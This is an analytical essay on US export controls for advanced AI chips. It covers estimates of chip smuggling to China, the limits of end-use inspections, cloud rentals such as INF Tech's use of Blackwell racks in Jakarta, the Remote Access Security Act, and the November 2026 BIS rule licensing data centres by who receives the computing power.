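Estimates of how many chips are diverted are much weaker than the evidence that diversion happens. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, put the number of high-performance GPUs smuggled into China in 2024 at an estimated 140,000. It gave neither a range nor a method, and it published the figure in an article urging Congress to pass an anti-smuggling bill. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, nearly three times the three-year quota that the abandoned Diffusion Rule set for a country in its middle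 tier.

The Financial Times found that chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China over three months, according to Transformer. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or some 130,000 a year at the same pace. This is close to the figure of 140,000, but a price of $20,000 would give 200,000 and a price of $50,000 would give 80,000. The pace may also have changed during the year, and the two figures may not cover the same period. Together they support only a rough range of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand chips a year.

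Individual shipments vary just as widely in size. Erich Grunewald, who studies the governance of AI compute at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a smuggled batch can be a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000 bound directly for a data centre. When a few large batches make up much of a total, missing or double-counting one changes the estimate substantially.

### What a visit can establish

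The traditional remedy for a doubtful address is an *end-use check*, in which officials visit the recipient to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared. BIS calls a check after delivery a post-shipment verification, and it carried one out at Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities on 24 June 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes this check as voluntary. An American agency has to rely on consent or on the local police to enter a building abroad.

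A good visit can establish a lot with little effort. Suppose a data centre is supposed to hold 10,000 chips and has sent 500 of them away. An inspector has the full list of serial numbers, picks 60 at random and asks to see each of those chips. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Checking sixty chips is enough to expose a 5 per cent shortfall 19 times out of 20, but only if the inspector chooses the chips and can read their serial numbers. Nvidia's attempts to inspect Megaspeed show how these conditions can fail. Some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia met resistance when it asked to examine certain units, according to Huang's testimony in The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Refusing to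 open a box is suspicious, but the inspector still can't tell whether it contains the right server, a different one or nothing.

A company that conducts a private inspection may also keep the result to itself. Huang could not confirm to the senators whether Nvidia had told Commerce about its concerns at the time.

Even a complete inventory shows only which chips were there on the day of the visit. If inspectors come once a year, a chip that leaves the next morning can be gone for twelve months before anyone notices. The recipient may be gone too. Grunewald says smuggling typically runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, and that the shell companies disappear afterwards. In that case, inspectors will learn that something is wrong, but too late to recover the chips or question the recipient.

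BIS has had very few people to make these visits. According to the Atlantic Council, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia in August 2025. Four of the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks in November 2026 are in that region. End-use inspections have historically reached less than 1 per cent of goods.

### Whether more inspectors would be enough

With numbers that low, arguably nobody has tested the destination rule properly. Smugglers supplying a data centre have to divert many deliveries, and each one is another chance to catch them. If inspectors check a random share *p* of deliveries, and a check always uncovers a diversion, the chance of catching someone at least once in *n* diverted deliveries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

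| Share of deliveries checked | 1 diverted delivery | 10 diverted deliveries | 50 diverted deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5 per cent | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20 per cent | 20% | 89% | over 99% |

Raising the check rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent greatly increases a persistent smuggler's risk of being caught, and a region with one officer would presumably benefit from four more. The table therefore supports hiring, even though it overstates the risk. It assumes that a check always works, which is optimistic for the reasons above, and smugglers who use a new company for each delivery avoid part of the cumulative risk, because catching one company need not expose the others.

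The Megaspeed case suggests that hiring more inspectors would not have been enough. BIS already suspected the company in 2024, and its agents visited in June 2025, but it did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Commerce had acted late, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. If that is right, the government had enough information to act and chose to wait.

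A more basic objection is that a shipping address records where someone meant to send a chip, while the rule depends on where the chip is. Inspections improve on the buyer's statement because the inspector has no stake in the sale, but the chip can be moved after a visit, so inspections have to continue for as long as it is worth stealing. The Atlantic Council instead proposes automatic location verification, which could check every chip more often than inspectors could. It also admits that BIS would need staff to follow up on the alarms.

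The two views differ less than they seem to on whether a chip stays where it was sent. A shipping address is a usable basis for regulation only if somebody checks often that the chip is still there, either by visiting or by measurement. How often they can check depends on funding and on how much checking the host government will tolerate. But even if inspectors found every chip that Megaspeed ever bought in Malaysia, the company's customers would still include Chinese companies.

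## Remote access: when the chip stays and its computing power is used elsewhere

A chip can stay where the seller shipped it while its user is in another country. The second premise of the argument from address to use, that people use a chip's computing power where the chip is, can therefore be false even if nobody lies or moves the chip.

### What crosses the border in a rental

In the invented case, a firm with a parent in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia. Suppose its engineers are in Shanghai and want to train a language model, which learns to continue text. The firm signs a contract with the Singapore company, which reserves some racks and sends login keys. The engineers copy a training program and a large body of text to the machines. The chips process the text in batches. After each batch, they calculate how to adjust the model's numbers to predict that text slightly better, exchange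 these corrections, and start on the next batch. Some weeks later, the engineers copy the finished model to Shanghai, and the Singapore company rents the racks to another customer.

The table gives rough sizes for a large model, assuming a line that carries 10 billion bits a second.

| What travels | Direction | Size | Time on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training program | Shanghai to Malaysia | A few megabytes | Under a second |
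| 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) at 4 bytes each | Shanghai to Malaysia | 60 terabytes | 13 hours |
| Progress reports during training | Malaysia to Shanghai | A few kilobytes a minute | Negligible |
| A model of 100 billion numbers at 2 bytes each | Malaysia to Shanghai | 200 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes |

Thirteen hours of copying adds little time to several weeks of training. The distance between Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur, about 3,800 kilometres, adds even less. Light in an optical fibre covers it in roughly 20 milliseconds, or somewhat more in practice because cables do not run straight.

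The distance between the chips matters a great deal. Each round of corrections is about as large as the model, and a training run may need a hundred thousand rounds. Sending each round to Shanghai and back on the same line would take more than five minutes and add about a year to the run. Operators therefore pack the chips close together and connect them with very fast links. But the customer takes no part in that exchange, and an engineer in Shanghai mostly watches a graph.

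Customers without a good internet connection can carry their data to the chips in person. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, for use on Nvidia chips in data centres there. A customs search of their luggage would have found no chips, and the chips' shipping papers would still have been accurate.

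### Why renting was not exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security first addressed cloud computing in a letter of 13 January 2009, responding to five questions from a company. Its main answer, which WilmerHale quote, was that the EAR do not cover the sale of computing capacity because the seller ships nothing to the user. The letter was an advisory opinion, which applies to the facts one company has supplied and is not a regulation. It still carried a lot of weight because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), no other major US export agency had issued formal guidance on the cloud by 2013.

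The rest of the letter required the provider to know little about its customers, and it did not have to ask their nationality. Sending them software or manuals that were not publicly available could be an export, but providing the computing power was not. The main exception was that an American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in a D:4 country, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that it would. But the company that wrote to BIS had said that a provider has "no visibility" of what its customers run, and a provider that neither sees the work nor asks about the customer will rarely learn enough to need a licence.

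BIS also considered who exports the results. Normally it would be the user, who benefits most from having them sent abroad. But under the EAR an exporter must be a person in the United States, which rules out a foreign user, and BIS ordinarily did not regard the provider as the exporter either. Results could therefore leave the country without anyone having an exporter's duties.

One of the five questions was about an existing restriction on remote use. Under Licence Exception APP, exporters could ship certain computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them physically or "computationally". BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which many machines share the work and nobody can tell which customer is using which machine. That was a reasonable description of cloud computing in 2009, but it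 fits AI chip rental much less well, because a customer training a large model usually reserves particular machines for weeks, and the operator knows which ones.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the same reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends data and gets processed data back, so the program itself has not left the country. The opinion applied this reasoning even to some encryption software that the EAR restrict for certain foreign governments. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objects that the user gets what an installed copy would provide, apart from a slight lag on a poor connection. The objection is stronger for AI chips, since very few people want a chip for anything but its calculations.

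Companies relied on these opinions. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing about technology, thought they completed the explanation of how a provider could lawfully serve users abroad without export authorisation. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) says that cloud companies had based their compliance on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

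### A rule that follows people

Export law can apply even when no object leaves the country. Under § 734.13 of the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads the controlled design files of an AI chip in a Californian laboratory, the EAR treat her employer as having exported the technology to China.

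Now suppose the engineer goes home to Shanghai and rents two thousand of the finished chips from a cloud company. Under the 2009 advice, the rental is not an export, whoever she is. The cloud company does not have to ask her nationality, although her former employer had to know it.

The difference arises because the deemed export rule is meant to protect knowledge, such as the design of a chip, which a person can take home and use to build more chips. Running a program on a chip does not teach someone how to make one, so there would be little reason to apply the rule to rentals if the aim were only to stop China from copying American chips. But BIS says it controls AI chips because of what people can do with them, which depends more on being able to use a chip than on understanding its design.

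An opinion that BIS lists under 11 January 2011 as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export if it employs foreign IT staff who might see a customer's controlled data. Nixon Peabody (2011) reports that BIS did not regard the provider as a deemed exporter, and that the opinions made the user responsible for compliance. That arrangement works if the user is an American manufacturer that can lose its export privileges, but it works badly if the user is a firm in Shanghai that US officials distrust.

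### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips that it could not have bought for its offices in China, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server builder. Aivres sold 32 racks, each with 72 Blackwell-generation chips, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat had them installed in Jakarta by October 2025, and INF Tech rented them.

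Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat went ahead with the purchase, so Indosat was not simply renting out spare capacity. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations, though only INF Tech signed. PC Gamer adds that Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged military work. It also writes that the chips "made their way to China", but the chips were in Jakarta and only their computing power was used from China.

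Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers called the arrangement entirely legal. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Entity List. Sellers did not need a licence at the time to ship such chips to Indonesia, and BIS did not regard the rental as an export.

The 2023 headquarters test makes this less certain, because it applied in any country if the chips were "for" a company based in China. Indosat was the buyer, but in November 2026 BIS stated that this existing requirement also applied when a company based in China was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the total computing power. WilmerHale describe the earlier position on access through third countries as "less settled". The published accounts do not give INF Tech's share of the computing power at the Jakarta site, but if it was more than half, the original shipment may have needed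 a licence on BIS's reading.

The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for the deal, but BIS could have granted one. The 32 racks have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million. That is roughly three times what a single buyer in a middle-tier country could have taken in a year without using its country's quota, but only about a tenth of Indonesia's three-year quota. Tom's Hardware's claim that the rule would have prevented the deal is therefore probably too strong.

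INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that foreign customers face the same regulation whether they are American or Chinese. Critics reply that a company's present business offers little assurance, because Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state. Both sides can be right about the facts, but they disagree about whether a regulator should consider what a tenant does now or who could give it orders later.

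The evidence on larger companies is thinner. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, an article on a Polish technology site, mentions allegations that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained their Qwen and Doubao language models on Nvidia chips in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. It does not say how many chips they used or who owned the buildings. If the operators had bought the chips for a range of customers, the 2009 advice would have applied more clearly to these rentals than to INF Tech's. The US government has made a similar allegation about another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, and NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Moonshot also sought access to chips through data centres in Europe. If so, a restriction on a few Asian countries would not have blocked that route.

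### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to give BIS an explicit power over such rentals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which most of the EAR rest, authorises controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the version that the House of Representatives passed, adds remote access as a fourth category throughout the 2018 act, including the parts on licences and penalties. It defines remote access by four conditions:

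1. The item is subject to US jurisdiction under the 2018 act.
2. A foreign person gets access to it through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. That person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The access must also be at least negligent, though the bill leaves the stricter standard of proof for crimes unchanged. Passing the bill would not in itself ban any rental, because BIS would still have to write a rule. The Secretary would have to keep the responsible congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the economic effects, but would not need their approval.

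Some of the bill's supporters described it inaccurately in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Michael Baumgartner told the House that the definition covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. It covers any foreign person, so the Secretary could in principle regulate a biologist in Oxford who uses a server in Virginia. Gabe Amo said that the bill "demands" that the administration act, but the text only permits it to, so a future Secretary could use the power very broadly or not at all.

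Read literally, the third condition excludes anyone working at the same location as the chips. If the engineers with the hard drives used a terminal inside the Malaysian data centre, their access would not be remote, though it presumably would be if they did the same training from a hotel across the road and took the same model home. BIS might be able to deal with engineers working inside the data centre under its existing rules on end users, but not under this definition.

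Michael Lawler, the bill's sponsor, had introduced an earlier version in April 2024, which reached the Senate Banking Committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new version by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the same Senate committee, which already had a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 3519* (2025), from two Republicans and two Democrats. According to PolicyRisk's *S3519*, the Senate bill differs in that the power would expire after ten years and Commerce would have to publish a report within one year.

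The Senate had not passed either bill by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked for the Act. BIS then issued its November 2026 rule without it, which has opened a dispute over the agency's authority.

The idea has moved to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the act now contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms, and that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The provisions are not yet law, but they have a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. They may also be stricter than Lawler's bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised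 text as a permanent ban on both selling China the most advanced chips and giving it remote access to them, but Eastland says the ban on sales would last at least 18 months.

### Whether a rented chip is safer than a sold one

All four members who spoke in the House debate supported the bill, though 22 members voted against it. Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

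For training, Huizenga is largely right that renting chips is equivalent to buying them. The Jakarta racks can do about 10 million trillion 8-bit calculations a second at their peak. If a customer ran them at 40 per cent of that rate for thirty days, they would do about 10²⁵ calculations, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. With 16-bit numbers, it would take about twice as long. The customer can then copy the model to Shanghai in minutes, let the contract run out, and run the model on whatever chips it has at home.

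Unlike a buyer, a customer who rents chips cannot take them apart to study them or stockpile them in case of a diplomatic crisis. The customer also loses the computing power when the contract ends, which matters for a company that has to answer millions of users' questions every day. A ban on sales alone would therefore have some effect, but it would be least effective against the training of powerful models, which is what BIS worries about most.

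Defenders of renting emphasise that an operator can see who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and can end the service at any time. Nobody has that control over a chip sold to a company in Shenzhen. Usage records alone are useful evidence, because two thousand chips running together at full capacity for a month look very different from a web shop's servers. But the records are little help in identifying purpose, since a model for reading medical scans and one for reading satellite images can have similar usage.

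This control can prevent a training run only if someone is watching and acts before the run ends. Under the 2009 advice, operators had no general duty to check who their customers were. Indosat also holds the power to cut off a tenant in Jakarta, and it sees no reason to treat Chinese customers differently from American ones. Washington can threaten Indosat's next order of chips, and an operator that wants to stay competitive will take that seriously, but the threat does not stop a training run that is already half finished.

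Nvidia has similar leverage over its buyers and has reportedly begun to use it. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that the company will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify CNBC's account of Nvidia's warnings to buyers. A percentage limit favours large operators. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies, but one with 3,000 could not have taken on INF Tech, which would have used more than half of them.

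The control argument is a fair reason to prefer rentals to sales, but a much weaker reason to prefer rentals to allowing neither. The US government has approved sales too. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. If Alibaba's were all H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, they would have about 14 times the capacity of the Jakarta racks. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. But a government that would let Alibaba own that much computing power has trouble explaining why INF Tech should not rent a fourteenth as much in Indonesia. The best answer is probably that Blackwell chips are a generation ahead, though that matters less when a buyer can make up the difference with more chips.

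The other objection to a ban, which chip sellers also raised against the Diffusion Rule, is that customers will go to other suppliers. Many of those suppliers would not help them, since AMD's chips, for example, are subject to the same controls as Nvidia's. The main alternatives outside American control are chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon. Telepolis describes these as slower and more power-hungry, and says that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia even though Beijing is pressing them to buy at home. Companies that rent computing power in another country presumably do not think they can get equally good service at home, so a ban would probably hurt them somewhat for the next few years.

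It would also cost American sellers some business. Indosat found its Chinese tenant before it spent $100 million on American hardware, and might not have bought the hardware without that tenant. Nvidia told the Journal that the Biden administration's controls had "ceded ground to foreign rivals". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but a Chinese developer that can no longer rent computing power in Jakarta may well spend the money with Huawei, which can use it to improve its chips.

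Both policies depend on the operator knowing its tenants. Neither a ban nor a promise to monitor customers and cut them off works if a Shanghai firm can rent through a Dublin company that nobody has investigated. According to NDTV Profit, JPMorgan expects that enforcing the Remote Access Security Act could require Asian cloud providers to verify their customers and obtain licences. That would burden the providers, but allowing rentals safely would require much the same checks.

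## Licensing by who receives the computing power

Since 19 November 2026, a seller of AI chips may need a licence because of who will log in to them. The requirement is in § 744.24 of the EAR, the main provision of the November 2026 rule. It depends on the data centre's customers, so it applies to a data centre in Norway in the same way as to one in Malaysia. Other provisions, such as the one for the five countries, still depend on the destination.

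### The terms of § 744.24

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a seller needs a licence when all of these are true:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer that contains such chips, or related software or technology.
2. It is going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. That data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" *covered companies*, meaning companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country.
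4. The seller has "knowledge" of this, in the broad sense that export law gives the word.

The same test applies to reexports and in-country transfers. There are no licence exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS is stricter about sales. Its January 2026 licence policy (Federal Register, 2026) sets a presumption of denial for exports to covered companies, even when they operate outside the restricted countries. BIS would therefore probably refuse to let a Shanghai company's subsidiary own 800 H100s in Malaysia, but it might let the subsidiary rent them.

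The words "to or for" extend the provision beyond companies that log in themselves. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it also applies if the data centre's customer has no Chinese connection but trains a model for a covered company, takes part in training one, or provides the company with a model. If an Irish-owned Dublin company rents 800 H100s in Malaysia to train a model ordered by a Shanghai firm, a seller who knows of the order needs a licence to supply the chips, even though the Shanghai firm never gets a login. Providing a model is a much broader category. A French company that runs a chatbot in Malaysia and sells subscriptions to a Shanghai car maker arguably provides the car maker with a model, and it is unclear how much of the French company's rented capacity would then count towards the threshold.

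WilmerHale points out that § 744.24, unlike the five-country provision, has no exception for data centres run by US companies.

The rule does exempt recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or adverts to show someone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exemption does not cover systems with generative models. A tenant that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model on the same chips at night would not qualify.

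### Counting to twelve million

At 15,832 TPP for each H100, the number of chips at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so a covered company passes it with 758 chips. That is 95 servers of eight chips each, which together draw roughly a megawatt of power. National Law Review made the same estimate for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to pass the threshold |
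|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is fixed, so as chips improve, a covered company can rent fewer of them before reaching it. The 32 GB200 racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta come to about seven times the threshold.

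TPP measures peak performance, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long. A covered company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for two years does not, even though the second could do about 300 times as much computing.

BIS also adds up access across *linked data centres*, which § 744.24(d)(2) defines as facilities whose networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The link can be digital, so several sites of one cloud company may well count as one. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the capacity they rent to covered companies from the rest.

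A covered company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 111 million TPP, without passing the threshold with any of them. Training one large model across distant sites is very slow, which limits what the company gains. But it could train a smaller model on each cluster, or use the clusters to answer a great many users' questions.

It is less clear whether different customers' computing power is added together. If two unrelated covered companies each rent 400 H100s in one building, each is well below the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this an open question. WilmerHale's description of the calculation suggests that BIS would combine them, and a careful operator will assume so.

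### Tenants who arrive after the chips

Suppose the Singapore company in the invented case has 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, all rented to local banks. One bank leaves, and the firm with the Shanghai parent takes over 800 chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even when the chips stay in place under the same operator. The Singapore company therefore needs a licence before it opens the new account, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

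Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier who ships without a licence must notify the recipient that it will need one if it later provides covered companies with computing power above the threshold. A recipient that has been notified will find it hard to claim later that it did not know the rule. BIS can also impose the licence requirement by informing a particular company that certain items present an unacceptable risk of restricted use or diversion, according to K&L Gates' *BIS Targets Remote Access To Advanced Computing* (2026).

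A separate provision, § 744.24(b)(3), covers existing tenants. An operator that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by that date, not just have applied for it. The rule does not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

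### The older rule and its 50 per cent test

The 2023 headquarters test in § 744.23(a)(3) applies to chips "for" a covered company. BIS interprets this to include chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power.

The new provision is based on how much computing power covered companies receive, and the older one on their share of the data centre, so a tenant can pass one test but fail the other.

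| Data centre | Rented by a covered company | Aggregate TPP rented | More than 12 million? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s | 800 (40 per cent) | 12,665,600 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60 per cent) | 9,499,200 | No | Yes |

In a data centre with more than about 1,500 H100s, anyone who rents over half of them also passes the 12 million threshold. For new shipments, the older test therefore matters mainly in smaller data centres. As BIS states it, that test has no minimum size, so renting five chips in an eight-chip data centre would be enough to trigger it. Nvidia reportedly refuses to supply customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. This policy resembles the older test, and a buyer could comply with Nvidia's policy while passing the new threshold many times over.

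The older test has a larger effect on shipments before November 2026, to which § 744.24 does not apply.

### From identifying customers to identifying theirs

The Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for cloud providers in January 2024. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, describes its requirements. Providers would have had to find out which of their users were foreign, which would have meant asking American users for proof too. For each foreign user, they would have kept a name, address, payment details, phone number, and the internet address and time of every login. If a provider learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model that could be used in cyber attacks, it would have had to report the customer to Commerce.

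CDT supported the aim but objected that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from disclosing such customer details without a subpoena or other legal process. It also thought collecting so much data might violate European data protection law. Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* still says that implementing the Remote Access Security Act would require know-your-customer duties of this kind.

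BIS took a narrower step in January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case licence review for some chips going from the United States to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so the H200 qualifies but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. Applicants must also meet a know-your-customer condition on remote access and disclose remote users, because a data centre in Shenzhen could rent the chips to a military laboratory or to a company in Iran. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the policy to be hard to enforce. The disclosures come from applicants who want the licence, so BIS needs another way to check them.

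The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to find out how their buyers check their own customers. To sell to the Singapore company, an American server maker must obtain this information and be able to give it to BIS (Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1)). The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included ownership so that companies cannot avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. If a customer rents chips to train or supply models for others, the data centre may have to ask about those clients as well.

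If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the server maker has a *red flag*, a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead. Until then, the law presumes that the maker knows of a restricted use. The Census Bureau's older advice about distributors who keep their customers secret was that a seller shows due diligence by asking. Under Note 3, a seller who gets no answer must find the information elsewhere, apply for a licence or give up the sale. This is a substantial change from the 2009 advice on cloud computing.

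It is not obvious how much information is sufficient. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasise the data centre's screening practices and procedures, whereas Jones Day say that suppliers must ask whether the customers are from the restricted countries. The difference matters to an operator that is willing to describe its procedures but does not want to give its customer list to a supplier that may also sell to its competitors. Both firms expect operators to need more information about their customers than they have usually collected. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) extends the warning to companies that finance data centres, because a borrower that loses its largest tenant in February may have trouble repaying its loan.

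### What the checks can establish

An operator can learn a lot about a direct customer that rents under its own name. The contract states how many chips the customer may use, company registers in many countries list directors and shareholders, and payments come from an identifiable bank account. Login records show roughly where the users are, unless they route their connections through another country. These checks would easily have identified INF Tech, which signed its own contract in Jakarta.

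Resellers are much harder to check. If a company in Dubai rents 800 H100s from an operator in Malaysia and rents them out by the hour to forty customers, the operator deals only with the Dubai company. It can require the reseller by contract to name those customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to amend existing contracts to do this. But the operator will usually depend on the reseller for the names, and if one of the forty customers is also a reseller, it will depend on that company too.

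The presumption from silence applies to a reseller that refuses to answer, but a reseller may avoid it by giving a plausible false list of customers. If that list counts as sufficient information, BIS would have to show that the supplier or operator had reason to doubt it. Dishonest resellers therefore have a better chance of keeping their supply than honest ones that promised their customers confidentiality.

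Usage records can reveal a large training run, but they may not show whether the customer is training a language model or an exempt video recommender, because the two often use similar mathematics. To confirm the exemption, an operator would have to inspect the customer's programs and data repeatedly, since the customer can start a different program at any time.

Even a full inspection would not necessarily show who the work is for. In the Dublin example, the programs and training data could look the same whether the client was in Shanghai or Stuttgart. The evidence would be in a contract or invoice in the Dublin company's files, which the operator in Malaysia has no right to see unless it negotiated that right.

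### Whether BIS had the power

WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to go beyond the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by regulating a service, often one that one foreign company provides to another. The firm takes BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* likewise describes the Act as expanding BIS's authority.

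BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because the headquarters test already restricted shipments to the same companies. This is a good argument for the policy, but it does not show that the 2018 act permits it.

A more useful legal defence is that § 744.24 formally places a condition on moving hardware. BIS has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use an item, for instance when the item might help to build missiles. Its legal position is fairly strong when a supplier ships new servers to a data centre that the supplier knows will rent them to covered companies.

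BIS's position is less secure when a new tenant wants to use chips that are already installed. Nothing is shipped, so the licence requirement depends on treating the new use as an in-country transfer. The definition of that term includes a change in end use, which gives BIS a textual argument, but in practice the operator has to ask the US government for permission to provide a service.

The 90-day provision for existing tenants is the hardest to defend, since neither the chips nor their use has changed. According to WilmerHale, the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. BIS threatens "future export restrictions", which suggests that it is relying more on the operator's need for more chips than on a power to punish it for keeping its current tenants.

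By early December 2026, no lawsuit against the rule, amendment to it or further guidance had come to light. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), from 3 December, still describes the rule in its original form. The 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, which makes a challenge harder, and companies that need licences may be reluctant to sue the agency that issues them. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing data centres need their licences. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale take as evidence of a split between agencies over whether to issue it.

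### The dispute over past shipments

BIS's interpretation of § 744.23(a)(3) is more controversial than the new provision because it applies to shipments that companies made before they had heard of the interpretation. BIS says companies in violation should submit a *voluntary self-disclosure*, which means reporting themselves in the hope of a lower penalty.

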